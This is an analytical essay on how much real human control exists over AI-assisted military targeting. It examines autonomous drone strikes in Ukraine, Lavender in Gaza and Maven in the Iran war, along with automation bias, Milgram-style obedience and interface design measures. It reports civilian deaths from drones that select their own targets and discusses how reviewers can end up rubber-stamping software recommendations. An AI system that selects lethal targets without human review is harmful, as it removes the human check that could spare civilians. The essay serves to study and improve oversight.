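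Kokhanovskyy is not a neutral witness, because he is developing a battery of 64 interceptor drones and, according to Small Wars Journal, wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting. The journal treats his story as important "if true", whereas Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, presents the deaths as fact. The journal's more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The story is plausible, since both armies were starting to fly drones with machine vision at about that time, but Kokhanovskyy is its only source.

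If this is true, the operators' control depended on what they knew about the area before the launch. Kokhanovskyy said everything the drones found there would die. That would include any wounded soldier, medic, man trying to surrender, or villager who had never left. The operators may have had good reason to think only Russian soldiers were present. But this was apparently the first such test in combat, so they had little evidence of how the software would behave there, and they had no way to stop the attack if they were wrong.

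### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is much more evidence about a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation published in August. Russian operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. As one approached, its software selected a target, most likely the station's propane tanks. It never reached them. Instead it flew into the side of a block of flats, where people had taken shelter, and blew up close to them. A 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48 died of their injuries.

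Three days earlier, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had warned that Russia was using an autonomous version of the Molniya on a large scale in the city. Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, quotes him as saying that drone detectors no longer protected people. Many detectors pick up radio signals, which a drone without a link doesn't send.

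Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody was flying them, but it doesn't show that software chose the target, since a missile that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a pilot either. Investigators also found stored pictures of the terrain, but these help a drone stay on course, not choose a target. The claim that software chose the target therefore depends on the drone's code, which Ukrainian specialists could read because the computer was not encrypted. They said the code showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

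All of these specialists and officials were Ukrainian. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the computer in each, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly confirmed that its drones choose targets, as Outlook India points out. There is strong evidence that the drone had no pilot, but weaker evidence of what its software was aiming at in the last few seconds, since the drone hit something else.

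Accounts of the attack also differ on how much the operators chose. In Meduza's version, an operator programs the drone to fly to a specific place, such as a petrol station, and the drone picks an object there. Hindustan Times reports that operators sent it to an area without designating a target. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, they programmed it to destroy propane tanks at the station. If the operators chose the tanks at this station, the drone might count as semi-autonomous under the US definition, which lets an operator select a specific group of targets. If they sent it to look for any fuel tank in the neighbourhood, it was an autonomous weapon, though the people sheltering nearby would have been in much the same danger either way.

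As far as anyone knows, the software did not mistake these people for a target. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station. A piloted drone can hit a wall too, although a pilot who saw people there could have tried to steer away. The lack of a link to a pilot removed that chance to abort, but it doesn't explain the choice of a petrol station in a city. Whoever sent explosives there had already put civilians at great risk and, as far as we know, made that decision without jamming, time pressure or machine advice.

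Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". An artillery crew that shells a petrol station doesn't select its victims either, and we can still ask the crew and its commander why they fired at it. His argument is stronger for a drone that searches a wide area without contact with its operators and attacks something they never had in mind. He notes that verifying what the drone detected may be impossible afterwards. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did partly because some of the drones failed to explode.

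Bondar told the New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. But in her report that April, she wrote that Russia was still deploying the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Those casualties may have been injuries, or their cause may have been less certain. In either case, there may have been earlier killings that weren't documented.

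### Ukraine's rules and its own tests

Ukraine requires a person to make the final decision to strike. According to 24 Канал, Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st unmanned systems regiment told reporters that "we" don't use drones that select and hit targets without an operator. But according to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza adds that there have been no reports of deaths from those attacks.

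The two statements are compatible if the major meant only his regiment, or only regular use. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides whether to use the technology, according to Hindustan Times. In the ministry's tests that month, drones had to lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot's help. The ministry's assurance would be true even if a person only launched the drone and it picked its own target. To know whether the operator controls the attack, we need to know whether he or she chose the particular vehicle.

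Drones that shoot down other drones need less supervision, because their targets carry no people. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor doesn't need a human to approve each interception, according to The Cipher Brief. But in June 2026 the defence ministry described a new generation of interceptors whose operator selects the target and gives the command, Outlook India reports. An interceptor could still kill someone if its software mistook a crewed aircraft for a drone, as the Patriot crew's software mistook the Tornado for a missile.

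Ukraine also has a software system, Avengers, that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and other cameras. Humans still check the targets and decide which deserve scarce ammunition, and officials present the software as a filter for human judgment. The Cipher Brief raises the question of when exhausted analysts start approving whatever the software proposes, which would make their checks meaningless. That depends on how many analysts share the work and how many of the 12,000 targets they need to review, since nobody has to approve an attack for which the army has no ammunition.

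### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. The dispute about Lavender is over how people used its recommendations. According to initial press reports, people had only seconds to decide on each strike.

According to Outlook India's summary of the Israeli military's position, people make every decision: analysts identify targets with the help of software that cross-references information, authorised officers approve them, and operational commanders decide whether to strike. This answers the charge that a machine chooses whom to kill, but not the charge that people approve its choices too quickly, because an analyst, an officer and a commander can each approve a target in a few seconds.

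Kahn and colleagues call the reports of seconds-long decisions "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting from 2024, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted, or Israel's rules of engagement. They make this point only in a brief footnote and treat the wider controversy as outside the scope of their paper. The Cipher Brief, by contrast, writes that rubber-stamping "has already been observed" in Gaza, but gives no details.

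A made-up example shows why the confidence threshold matters. Suppose software scores 10,000 men on how likely they are to be fighters, and 500 of them are fighters. With a strict threshold, it recommends 300 fighters and 30 civilians as targets, so one recommendation in 11 is wrong. If the commander wants more targets and lowers the threshold, the same software recommends 450 fighters and 450 civilians. The change adds 150 fighters and 420 civilians to the list.

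An analyst then has to check the 900 names. If her job is to confirm each man's identity and check that his score is high enough, she may spend 20 minutes on every name and still approve all the civilians. Extra time would help only if she had other evidence about these men and was allowed to reject someone whose score met the threshold.

The two accounts of Lavender therefore describe different failures. If the first reports were right, the reviewers lacked time. If the later reporting is right, they may have had enough time, but the commander had already made the most important decision by accepting a certain rate of error. That would make it easier to say who is responsible, provided he understood what the threshold meant. Both accounts could also be true, because a low threshold produces more names and leaves less time to review each one.

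Kahn and colleagues attribute uncritical approval mostly to human error rather than to the software, except where standard procedures instruct operators to carry out its recommendations without thinking critically. The public evidence doesn't make clear whether Israeli analysts worked under such an instruction. A threshold can be an order to strike everyone above it, or just the point at which an analyst starts to investigate. The experiment with Israeli military personnel doesn't settle this either, because it measured what they were willing to approve, and a unit's procedures may not give them that choice.

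### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a successor to Project Maven's drone-video software. The system combines drone footage, satellite images and intercepted signals to help staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, reportedly used it extensively. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders now reached them in minutes, which helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

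According to an opinion article in Fair Observer, the operation hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The article also quotes Central Command's leader, Brad Cooper, who credited AI tools with helping his forces to "make faster decisions than the enemy". Cooper has an interest in presenting the campaign as a success, but his claim fits the other reports. The pace of the attacks is much better documented than how people reviewed the targets.

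We can't work out how long each review took from the pace of the strikes. One person checking all 1,000 targets in a day without a break would have had less than 90 seconds for each, but with 42 people on duty around the clock, each target could have received an hour. Planners may have chosen and checked many of the first day's targets long before the war began. We also can't infer the number of decisions from the number of weapons fired, because one target may need several weapons.

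A faster process also doesn't necessarily mean less careful checking. Suppose staff used to spend six hours collecting pictures and reports on a building, and a commander then took ten minutes to judge them. If software collects the same material in five minutes, the whole process takes 15 minutes, but the commander still has ten minutes to judge the material. He would spend less time on each building only if his superiors sent him more targets, or if he trusted the software's summary and stopped reading the reports.

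Reductions in staff may explain why this could happen. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. They describe this as a hundredfold reduction in time, but that factor matches the reduction in staff. If most of the 2,000 had been moving and sorting information, software could replace them without any loss of judgment. But some of them may have noticed errors, such as an outdated record of a building's use, and 20 people have fewer chances to do so.

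Officials have offered general assurances about human review in this war. The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" didn't define which decisions those are. A human in the loop could have examined every target for an hour or approved a list of 200 with one signature. To tell the difference, investigators would need to know how long each review took, how many of the software's suggestions people rejected, and how often checks after the strikes revealed a mistake.

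The war also brought the first combat use of LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000, compared with more than $2.5 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile. With drones this cheap, an army can afford to attack many more targets, and it may have more trouble supplying people to check those targets than supplying the weapons.

### Telling the losses of control apart

| Loss of control | What the operator can't do | Main reported example | Evidence needed |
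|---|---|---|---|
| No link to the drone | See the target or stop the attack after launch | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Wreckage, software and radio monitoring |
| No time to check | Examine a target before approving it | Initial reports on Lavender, now disputed | Number of reviewers and time spent on each target |
| An order to accept the machine's output | Reject a target that meets the commander's rule | Lavender, if its thresholds were binding | Written procedures and the treatment of people who refused |

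We know most about the missing link because drones crash and leave wreckage that the enemy can examine. The other two may be just as common, but the evidence for them is in military logs and orders, which outsiders rarely see.

Each loss needs its own remedy, as overload and misplaced trust do. A better radio would have let someone watch the drones in Zaporizhzhia, but it would not help an analyst with hundreds of names to check before morning. If she also has orders to approve everyone above a certain score, hiring ten more analysts would speed up approval without improving the review.

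When approval takes too long, commanders may decide that a drone no longer needs it and remove the link to its operator, which also makes the drone cheaper and harder to detect. The crew that launches such a drone may be acting on an order. Its members don't pick the final target, won't see the people near it and can tell themselves that the software does the rest. Anyone who has doubts about the target has to refuse before the launch, when there is nothing on the screen yet to object to.

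## Is deference to a machine a form of obedience?

Some writers on military technology expect operators to obey machines much as Milgram's volunteers obeyed the experimenter. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, cites Milgram and warns that people may come to see a computer interface as a legitimate authority. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, predicts that soldiers will follow a machine's solutions as if a seasoned veteran had ordered them. The reasoning has five steps:

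1. Many people in Milgram's experiments obeyed harmful orders.
2. They obeyed because an authority gave the orders.
3. A machine's recommendation carries a similar authority.
4. A drone operator is in much the same position as Milgram's teacher.
5. Operators will therefore rarely use their veto.

Operators may defer to machines even if obedience isn't the reason. In the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, people gave way to a robot in about two-thirds of disagreements, although nobody had ordered them to. But an armed force that wants operators to stop wrongful attacks needs to know why they defer.

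### From the shock machine to the drone screen

Many of Milgram's volunteers obeyed, but how many depended heavily on the situation. A drone operator's situation resembles several versions of his experiment at once. The victim is far away and other people do part of the work, and each of these conditions made volunteers more likely to obey. But a second officer may object over the radio, and few if any volunteers continued to the final shock when two authorities disagreed. So we can't predict from Milgram's results how often operators will refuse.

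It is also unclear whether authority caused the obedience in Milgram's experiments, and the rival explanations apply to machines to different degrees. Milgram thought people passed responsibility to the experimenter, and an operator could try to pass it to software. If people instead obeyed because they identified with the experimenter's purpose, an operator may identify with the army's purpose, but not with the software's, since it has none. A third explanation, gradual commitment, doesn't require authority. An operator who has approved 40 of the software's targets can't easily reject the next one for a flaw that those 40 may have shared. Someone who expects operators to veto few targets could therefore base that prediction on gradual commitment instead of authority, though gradual commitment explains little of the variation in obedience between versions of Milgram's experiment.

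The comparison between a recommendation and an order is weaker, because "authority" has two meanings. A commander's authority gives soldiers a reason to act, whether or not they agree with him, while an expert's authority gives people a reason to believe something. If an operator learns that the software often mistakes ambulances for trucks, she no longer has good reason to believe its labels, but she must still obey a lieutenant who has made several mistakes.

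Güneysu argues that soldiers who see the machine succeed repeatedly come to trust it too much and then treat its output as a command. He attributes this trust to the machine's apparent competence, and he offers no data to show that the trust turns into a sense of duty.

People also defer to sources that have no power to command them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He relied on his men's reports, but he can't have been obeying them, because he was their commander.

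The robot experiments give the comparison some support, since 18 of 20 people in Poland followed a robot's orders to give what they thought were electric shocks. But that robot told people to continue, whereas a label on a screen only identifies a truck. The label would work like an order only if somebody made operators feel that they had to accept it.

### Three operators who approve a strike

An obedient person and one with automation bias differ most in what they believe when they act. In the first of three imaginary cases, software identifies a rocket launcher on a truck, and the operator agrees. But she thinks an attack would be wrong because a dozen people are queuing for bread beside the truck. She tells her commander, who replies that the mission requires her to continue, and she fires. This is obedience, as in Milgram's experiments, where many participants objected and then pressed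 the next switch.

Another operator's software labels a lorry "rocket launcher" when it is carrying pipes. He is free to reject the label, but he believes it and fires, which is an example of automation bias. A more accurate label would help him, but a stronger right to refuse would not. Greater accuracy would not help the woman, because her software was already right.

In a third unit, the commander says the software is better than any of his analysts and demands a written explanation for every rejection. An operator thinks the load looks like pipes but approves the strike. She may have done so because the commander convinced her that the software is more accurate than she is, or because she wanted to avoid the paperwork and his displeasure, and the log would look the same in both cases.

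Civilian institutions already put people in this position. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many doubted that software could reliably predict an offender's behaviour, but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescribing system, may be flagged as overprescribers and could even lose their licences. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute such deference to institutional pressure, not automation bias. They also do not count it as automation bias when analysts approved Lavender's targets without having time to check them. Their account of Lavender relies on the early press reports that Kahn and colleagues dispute.

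To separate belief from pressure, researchers could ask operators in confidence what they think is on the truck before they decide. Suppose the software mislabels 100 trucks, and an operator privately recognises 40 of the mistakes but rejects only 10. She approved 60 strikes because she believed the label and 30 against her own judgment. If the commander stopped demanding written explanations, he could prevent at most those 30. The drone simulation and the West Point task had no commander who expected people to agree with the machine, so they can't show how often people defer against their own judgment under that pressure.

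The contrast between obedience and automation bias is less sharp if Milgram's critics are right that many of his volunteers trusted Yale to keep everyone safe. A teacher who heard screams and decided that the experimenter must know better was reasoning much like an operator who sees pipes and decides that the software must know better. The more teachers reasoned this way, the more Milgram's experiments are evidence of misplaced trust rather than of people knowingly doing wrong under orders.

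### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without looking at available evidence that contradicts it, from strong automation bias, in which they look at the evidence and follow the machine anyway. An operator who never zooms in on the lorry shows the weak form, while one who zooms in, notices the pipes and still accepts the label shows the strong form. An operator who is too busy to zoom in shows neither, because both forms require the evidence to be within practical reach.

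An experiment cited as evidence for the weak form had 120 final-year medical students use simulated prescribing software. Compared with having no software, wrong advice increased errors of omission by 33.3 percent, and errors of commission by 65.8 percent in the simpler cases, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistakes.

The main example of the strong form comes from a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, they replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 cases, about 7 percent of the estimates made with AI, as strong automation bias. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more frequent.

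One objection is that these experts may have been unsure of themselves, in which case deferring to the AI could have been reasonable. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the machine's reliability justifies, however unsure the person feels. This is a fair definition, but the outcome of a single case can't show whether trust was excessive. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time, people who trust it only as much as its reliability justifies will still sometimes accept its errors. Deferring did harm in 38 of the 67 cases and helped in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

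A trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues also cite gives better evidence. Players saw another player's past choices, judged whether that person would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 percent when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from a human expert. Many players evidently acted against their first assessment because of the AI label, even though they had no commander to please.

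Weak automation bias has little in common with obedience, because an operator who never looks at the load has no conflict between what he thinks and what he does. His fault is negligence, like that of a guard who waves a car through without opening the boot.

Strong automation bias comes closer to obedience, because the operator has evidence against the attack and disregards it. The explanation depends on what she believes when she approves the attack. If she now thinks the software is probably right that the "pipes" are launch tubes, she has changed her mind, perhaps for a bad reason. If she is still sure they are pipes, trust in the software can't explain her decision, because trusting it would mean doubting what she saw. She must have another reason, such as an order, fear of the consequences or habit.

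Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a case that combines the two, in which a radiologist is confident that a nodule is not benign but discharges the patient because he considers the software a higher authority. They call this inconsistent, and it is hard to see how he could remain confident while trusting the software more than himself. His behaviour would be much easier to understand if the hospital penalised doctors for overruling the software. So the cases that look most like obedience to a machine may involve obeying the people who set the rules for using it.

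### The interface as a moral buffer

An operator who doesn't obey the software may still use it to avoid feeling responsible. Cummings calls an interface a "moral buffer" when it lets people distance themselves from the moral weight of their actions. The screen separates the operator from the victim, and the computer seems to have made the decision. One of her examples is a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. Another is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation, but staff who rely on it can tell themselves that the computer decided to end life support.

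She did not test a weapon interface herself, so she supports the idea with other people's research. The military psychologist Dave Grossman argues that people resist killing less the farther they are from the victim, and that virtually nobody has refused to fire from a great distance. But crews who fire from afar also face less danger and often can't see whom they hit, so distance may not be the only reason they fire. Milgram's volunteers also obeyed less when the learner was in the same room.

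Drone video complicates both comparisons. An operator thousands of kilometres away may watch a family's house for weeks, while a bomber crew directly overhead never sees the people inside. If people hesitate because they see the victim, a remotely piloted drone may be a weaker buffer between attacker and victim than a bomber, and a drone with no video link would be a much stronger one.

Cummings also cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, which suggested that the students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. This is weak evidence about weapons, because someone can blame a computer for an error in an interview and still feel fully responsible for a missile they have fired.

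A more recent experiment measured how responsible people felt after supervising a drone, though the drone delivered packages. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, showed 274 people ten videos of a simulated drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI left all six actions available or narrowed the choice to four, two or one. The correct action was available in every video except the last, in which every action led to a crash so that everyone experienced a failure.

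People with only one action felt less responsible than the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood the situation less well. But people with two actions did not differ significantly from those with four or six, so even a small choice seems to have been enough to preserve their sense of responsibility. An operator who can only approve or reject a single target is closest to the group with one action.

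The group with one action also made the fastest and most accurate decisions, because the AI had removed every wrong answer. The arrangement that prevented the most crashes in this experiment thus made people feel least responsible. Participants in all groups rarely rejected every action. The counts by group add up to 50 out of about 2,800 decisions, although Faas and colleagues give the total as 44. This is weak evidence of whether operators would refuse to attack, because rejecting every action couldn't save the drone, whereas holding fire spares the people on the ground.

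The experiment also doesn't prove that interfaces act as moral buffers, which would make people feel less responsible than they are. People with only one available action did have less control, so they may have judged their responsibility correctly. It is also unclear whether they shifted the blame to the machine. Faas and colleagues state in their summary that judgments of the AI's responsibility didn't change, but their results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. Judgments of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly.

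Feeling less responsible may make people check automation less. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But when the researchers made pilots accountable, it had no significant effect. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without one causing the other. In a later flight simulation that Cummings describes, people did make fewer errors when they had to justify their decisions, so the evidence is mixed.

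Other people may judge an operator's responsibility differently than the operator does. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which operators take the blame for accidents they had limited power to prevent. An analyst who must approve every name above a certain score may feel that the software made the decision, while the public blames her for the attack and overlooks the commander who set the threshold.

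### Refusing orders and rejecting advice

One argument for keeping people involved is that they can refuse an unlawful order, while a machine carries out whatever its software permits. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, make a related argument for the freedom not to use force even when it would be lawful. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but don't oblige them to. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, whereas an autonomous weapon would have fired.

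Shany and Shereshevsky value this choice whether it comes from compassion or a whim, because it means that the target's fate is not yet settled. They accept that autonomous weapons might still be justified if they greatly reduced suffering. They also argue that decision support systems leave the choice intact, since even an operator who always defers could decide not to defer. In their view, this formal ability is enough. They point out that soldiers under heavy social pressure can still be criminally responsible for their actions.

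All of Milgram's teachers were formally able to refuse, and many still went to 450 volts. Shany and Shereshevsky explain why having a choice could matter morally, but they don't claim to show whether anyone will use it to stop an unlawful attack.

Jovchevski and colleagues set a higher standard, under which the operator must judge the reasons for and against each particular attack. An operator who sees contrary evidence but approves because the software is usually right has not done that. They consider the resulting mistake morally worse than the same mistake by a fully autonomous weapon. That difference would probably not matter to most victims, but the higher standard is the relevant one if the operator's job is to catch errors. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring can be reasonable when a machine is much more reliable and people can't verify its answers, though it is hard to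 see what the operator's approval adds in such cases.

The case for people as a safeguard against unlawful orders is stronger when an attack needs many of them. If *n* people must each do their part, and each refuses with probability *r* independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each person has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 10 percent with one person, 41 percent with five and 88 percent with twenty. If software lets one officer launch an attack that used to need twenty people, most of this protection disappears, even if that officer is no more obedient than the others were.

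Real groups would probably be less reliable than the formula suggests. People influence one another, and a commander can replace someone who refuses. To refuse an order because it is unlawful, people must also realise that it is. In the attacks on the Tornado, Flight 655 and the car in Kabul, the people in charge thought they were attacking an enemy. Ramos, who wants humans to keep the decision to kill, made the final decision himself and was wrong. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, so his story is better evidence that a human decision-maker can answer for a mistake than that he will avoid one.

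The experiments don't support the general claim, made by some, that people refuse too seldom to be relied on. When a machine wrongly disagreed with them, West Point cadets abandoned far fewer of their correct answers than people in the drone simulation did. Neither result shows how often soldiers would refuse an unlawful order, because rejecting a machine's bad advice doesn't require defying anyone. A cadet who is good at spotting the software's mistakes might still fire when her commander insists.

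Even a veto that people seldom use can save lives. If software proposes 100 wrongful attacks and an operator stops 30, 70 go ahead. But a commander who counts on the operator to catch mistakes may accept software that makes more of them. If the software now proposes 150 wrongful attacks and the operator again stops 30 percent, 105 go ahead, more than the original software would have caused with no operator checking it.

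## Design conditions and what current rules require

An armed force that counts on operators to catch the software's mistakes has to give them a real chance to do so. Human-factors researchers have proposed measures for operators who trust the software too much, have no time to check it, or feel unable to refuse. They have tested most of these measures on pilots, students and online volunteers doing harmless tasks, and few on people approving real or simulated attacks.

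### When the operator trusts the software too much

One measure is to hide the software's label until the operator has recorded her own. An operator who sees the label "rocket launcher" first tends to look for things that fit it. If she has already written "pipes", she will notice that the software's label is different.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested measures of this kind, which they call cognitive forcing, on 199 people making nutrition decisions with an AI's help. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Those who faced one of these obstacles followed wrong suggestions less often than those who only got explanations. But participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, and the obstacles helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than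 people who don't. An operator who finds the first question a nuisance may click any answer to get past it.

Answering first can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists an AI tool for reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer to complete the task.

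Whether it is worth having operators answer before they see the software's answer depends on how accurate the software is. Suppose an operator is right 70 percent of the time, makes errors independently of the software, and gives way in 60 percent of their disagreements. Suppose also that answering first lowers that share to 40 percent. If the software is right half the time, the operator's final accuracy rises from 58 to 62 percent, but if the software is right 90 percent of the time, it falls from 82 to 78 percent.

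The closest test involving a weapon is the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues. Participants always answered before the robot did, but still abandoned about half of the correct answers it contradicted. However, they could no longer check the picture when they reconsidered.

To decide when to defer to the software, an operator needs to know how reliable it is in the conditions she faces. An overall accuracy figure can mislead her. Suppose the software labels 900 vehicles in open desert and gets 97 percent right, then labels 100 in towns and gets 70 percent right. Its overall accuracy is about 94 percent. An operator over a town who knows only that figure expects about 6 wrong labels in 100 but gets 30.

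In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with software that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the software was overall. The other half also saw its current confidence level. Those pilots had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

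This is good evidence from trained professionals, but an enemy, unlike ice, can try to deceive the software. An enemy who learns what the software recognises can paint a truck or build a decoy, and last month's test results may then no longer apply. An army would also have to test the software in every kind of place where it plans to use it, and the screen should show when there are no test results for that kind of place. The figures need to come from someone other than the manufacturer, because the West Point cadets relied more on an adviser described as well tested, even though the description was unrelated to its accuracy.

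### Explanations and evidence

Designers often try to correct trust by showing operators how the software reached its recommendation. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. A software agent recommended two ranked plans for each mission. Its first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intent.

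Each participant worked with three versions of the screen. The first gave basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third added the agent's uncertainty. As the screen showed more, participants used the agent's advice better without taking longer or finding the work harder. They also trusted the agent more, although it was wrong equally often with all three versions, so the rise in trust was not an improvement in itself.

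This study is among the closest to drone control, but its participants chose between plans for vehicles rather than deciding whether to kill someone. They could also catch the agent's mistakes by checking information that the agent hadn't used. An operator who has only the software's picture of a truck can't check it that way.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* and concluded that explanations often fail to improve decisions. Both very technical and very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti recommend designs that make people verify the AI's answers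 themselves.

The software's explanation of a label is another claim, so the operator still needs evidence to test the label. If the software marks part of the truck in red and adds "tube-shaped load" to explain its label, the load could still be pipes, which are tube-shaped too. A second camera angle that shows the open ends of the pipes would give the operator that evidence. It is also harder to get, because the drone has to fly round the truck, send more video over a link that the enemy may be jamming, and stay in view for longer.

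Operators also need to have seen the software fail. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 people were trained to run a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked the computer's advice more thoroughly than the others did, but the training did not eliminate the risk that people would follow a wrong diagnosis.

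The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had never practised on that kind of false alarm. Such practice takes time away from other training, and a course full of software errors could teach operators to distrust software that is usually right.

Practice with planted mistakes also shows how often an operator catches them. Airports do something similar by projecting fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If an instructor hides 50 wrong labels among a month's exercises and the operator rejects 30, her measured catch rate is 60 percent, and her true rate probably lies between 46 and 74 percent. An army could safely plant false targets among live requests only if it were certain that approving one could never release a weapon.

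### When requests arrive too fast

Limiting how many strike requests an operator receives matters more for preventing overload than limiting how many aircraft the operator supervises, because better autopilots don't shorten the review of a strike. If each review takes 90 seconds, an operator who should be busy no more than 70 percent of the time can handle up to 28 requests an hour.

The best evidence for a limit is the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, in which attacks on cancelled targets rose from one to seven in the harder session. The experiment simulated weapons but didn't test a limit, and nobody knows whether 70 percent is the right level for approving strikes.

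Capping the number of requests each operator reviews means the army must either add operators or carry out fewer attacks. Sixty requests an hour would need three operators. If the army has only one, the software must select which 28 requests she sees each hour, so its ranking partly determines the targets. The commander should therefore know what the software ranks first. Ranking by certainty of identification will produce a very different list from ranking by the value of the target.

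A minimum review time keeps operators from approving a target the moment it appears. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that people given more time relied less on an AI's answer as their starting point. In a second experiment, giving people more time and an explanation when the AI's confidence was low improved their decisions in the low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong.

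Review time is scarce, so it makes sense to spend it on cases where the software's confidence is low, but this gives no protection when the software is wrong with high confidence. The software classified the Tornado as a missile because the jet met its criteria for one. A minimum review time also can't make operators think about the decision, since they may wait out the 90 seconds while looking at another screen. Without a cap on requests, a minimum also lengthens the queue, which gives operators more reason to rush whatever part of the review they control.

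The last measure against overload is to set what happens to requests the operator doesn't get to. If an attack goes ahead unless she objects, her silence counts as approval. Suppose software proposes 600 targets, 10 percent of them wrong, and the operator fails to reach 60. If she only has a veto, the drones attack all 60, including about 6 wrong targets. If the drones need her approval, they attack none and miss about 54 correct ones.

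The experiments by Ruff's team provide little evidence of how large these losses are in practice, but the design of each arrangement determines which error it produces. Waiting for approval does the most harm in defence, where a ship that holds fire against an incoming missile until an officer is free may lose its crew.

### When the operator feels unable to refuse

Better evidence doesn't help an operator who sees the pipes and approves the strike to avoid trouble. To help her, the unit has to make rejecting a target no more trouble than approving it. If it requires a written explanation for every rejection, it could require one for every approval too, or drop the requirement altogether. It could also keep rejections out of performance reports unless there is evidence of bad faith.

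No experiment appears to have tested whether protecting soldiers who refuse makes them more likely to do so. Milgram's results suggest that it could, because people refused far more often when the experimenter was out of the room or when two authorities disagreed. But an operator who rejects a target label usually has no hostile commander beside her. Protecting refusals also has a military drawback, since some operators will let real enemies go, and those enemies may then kill someone.

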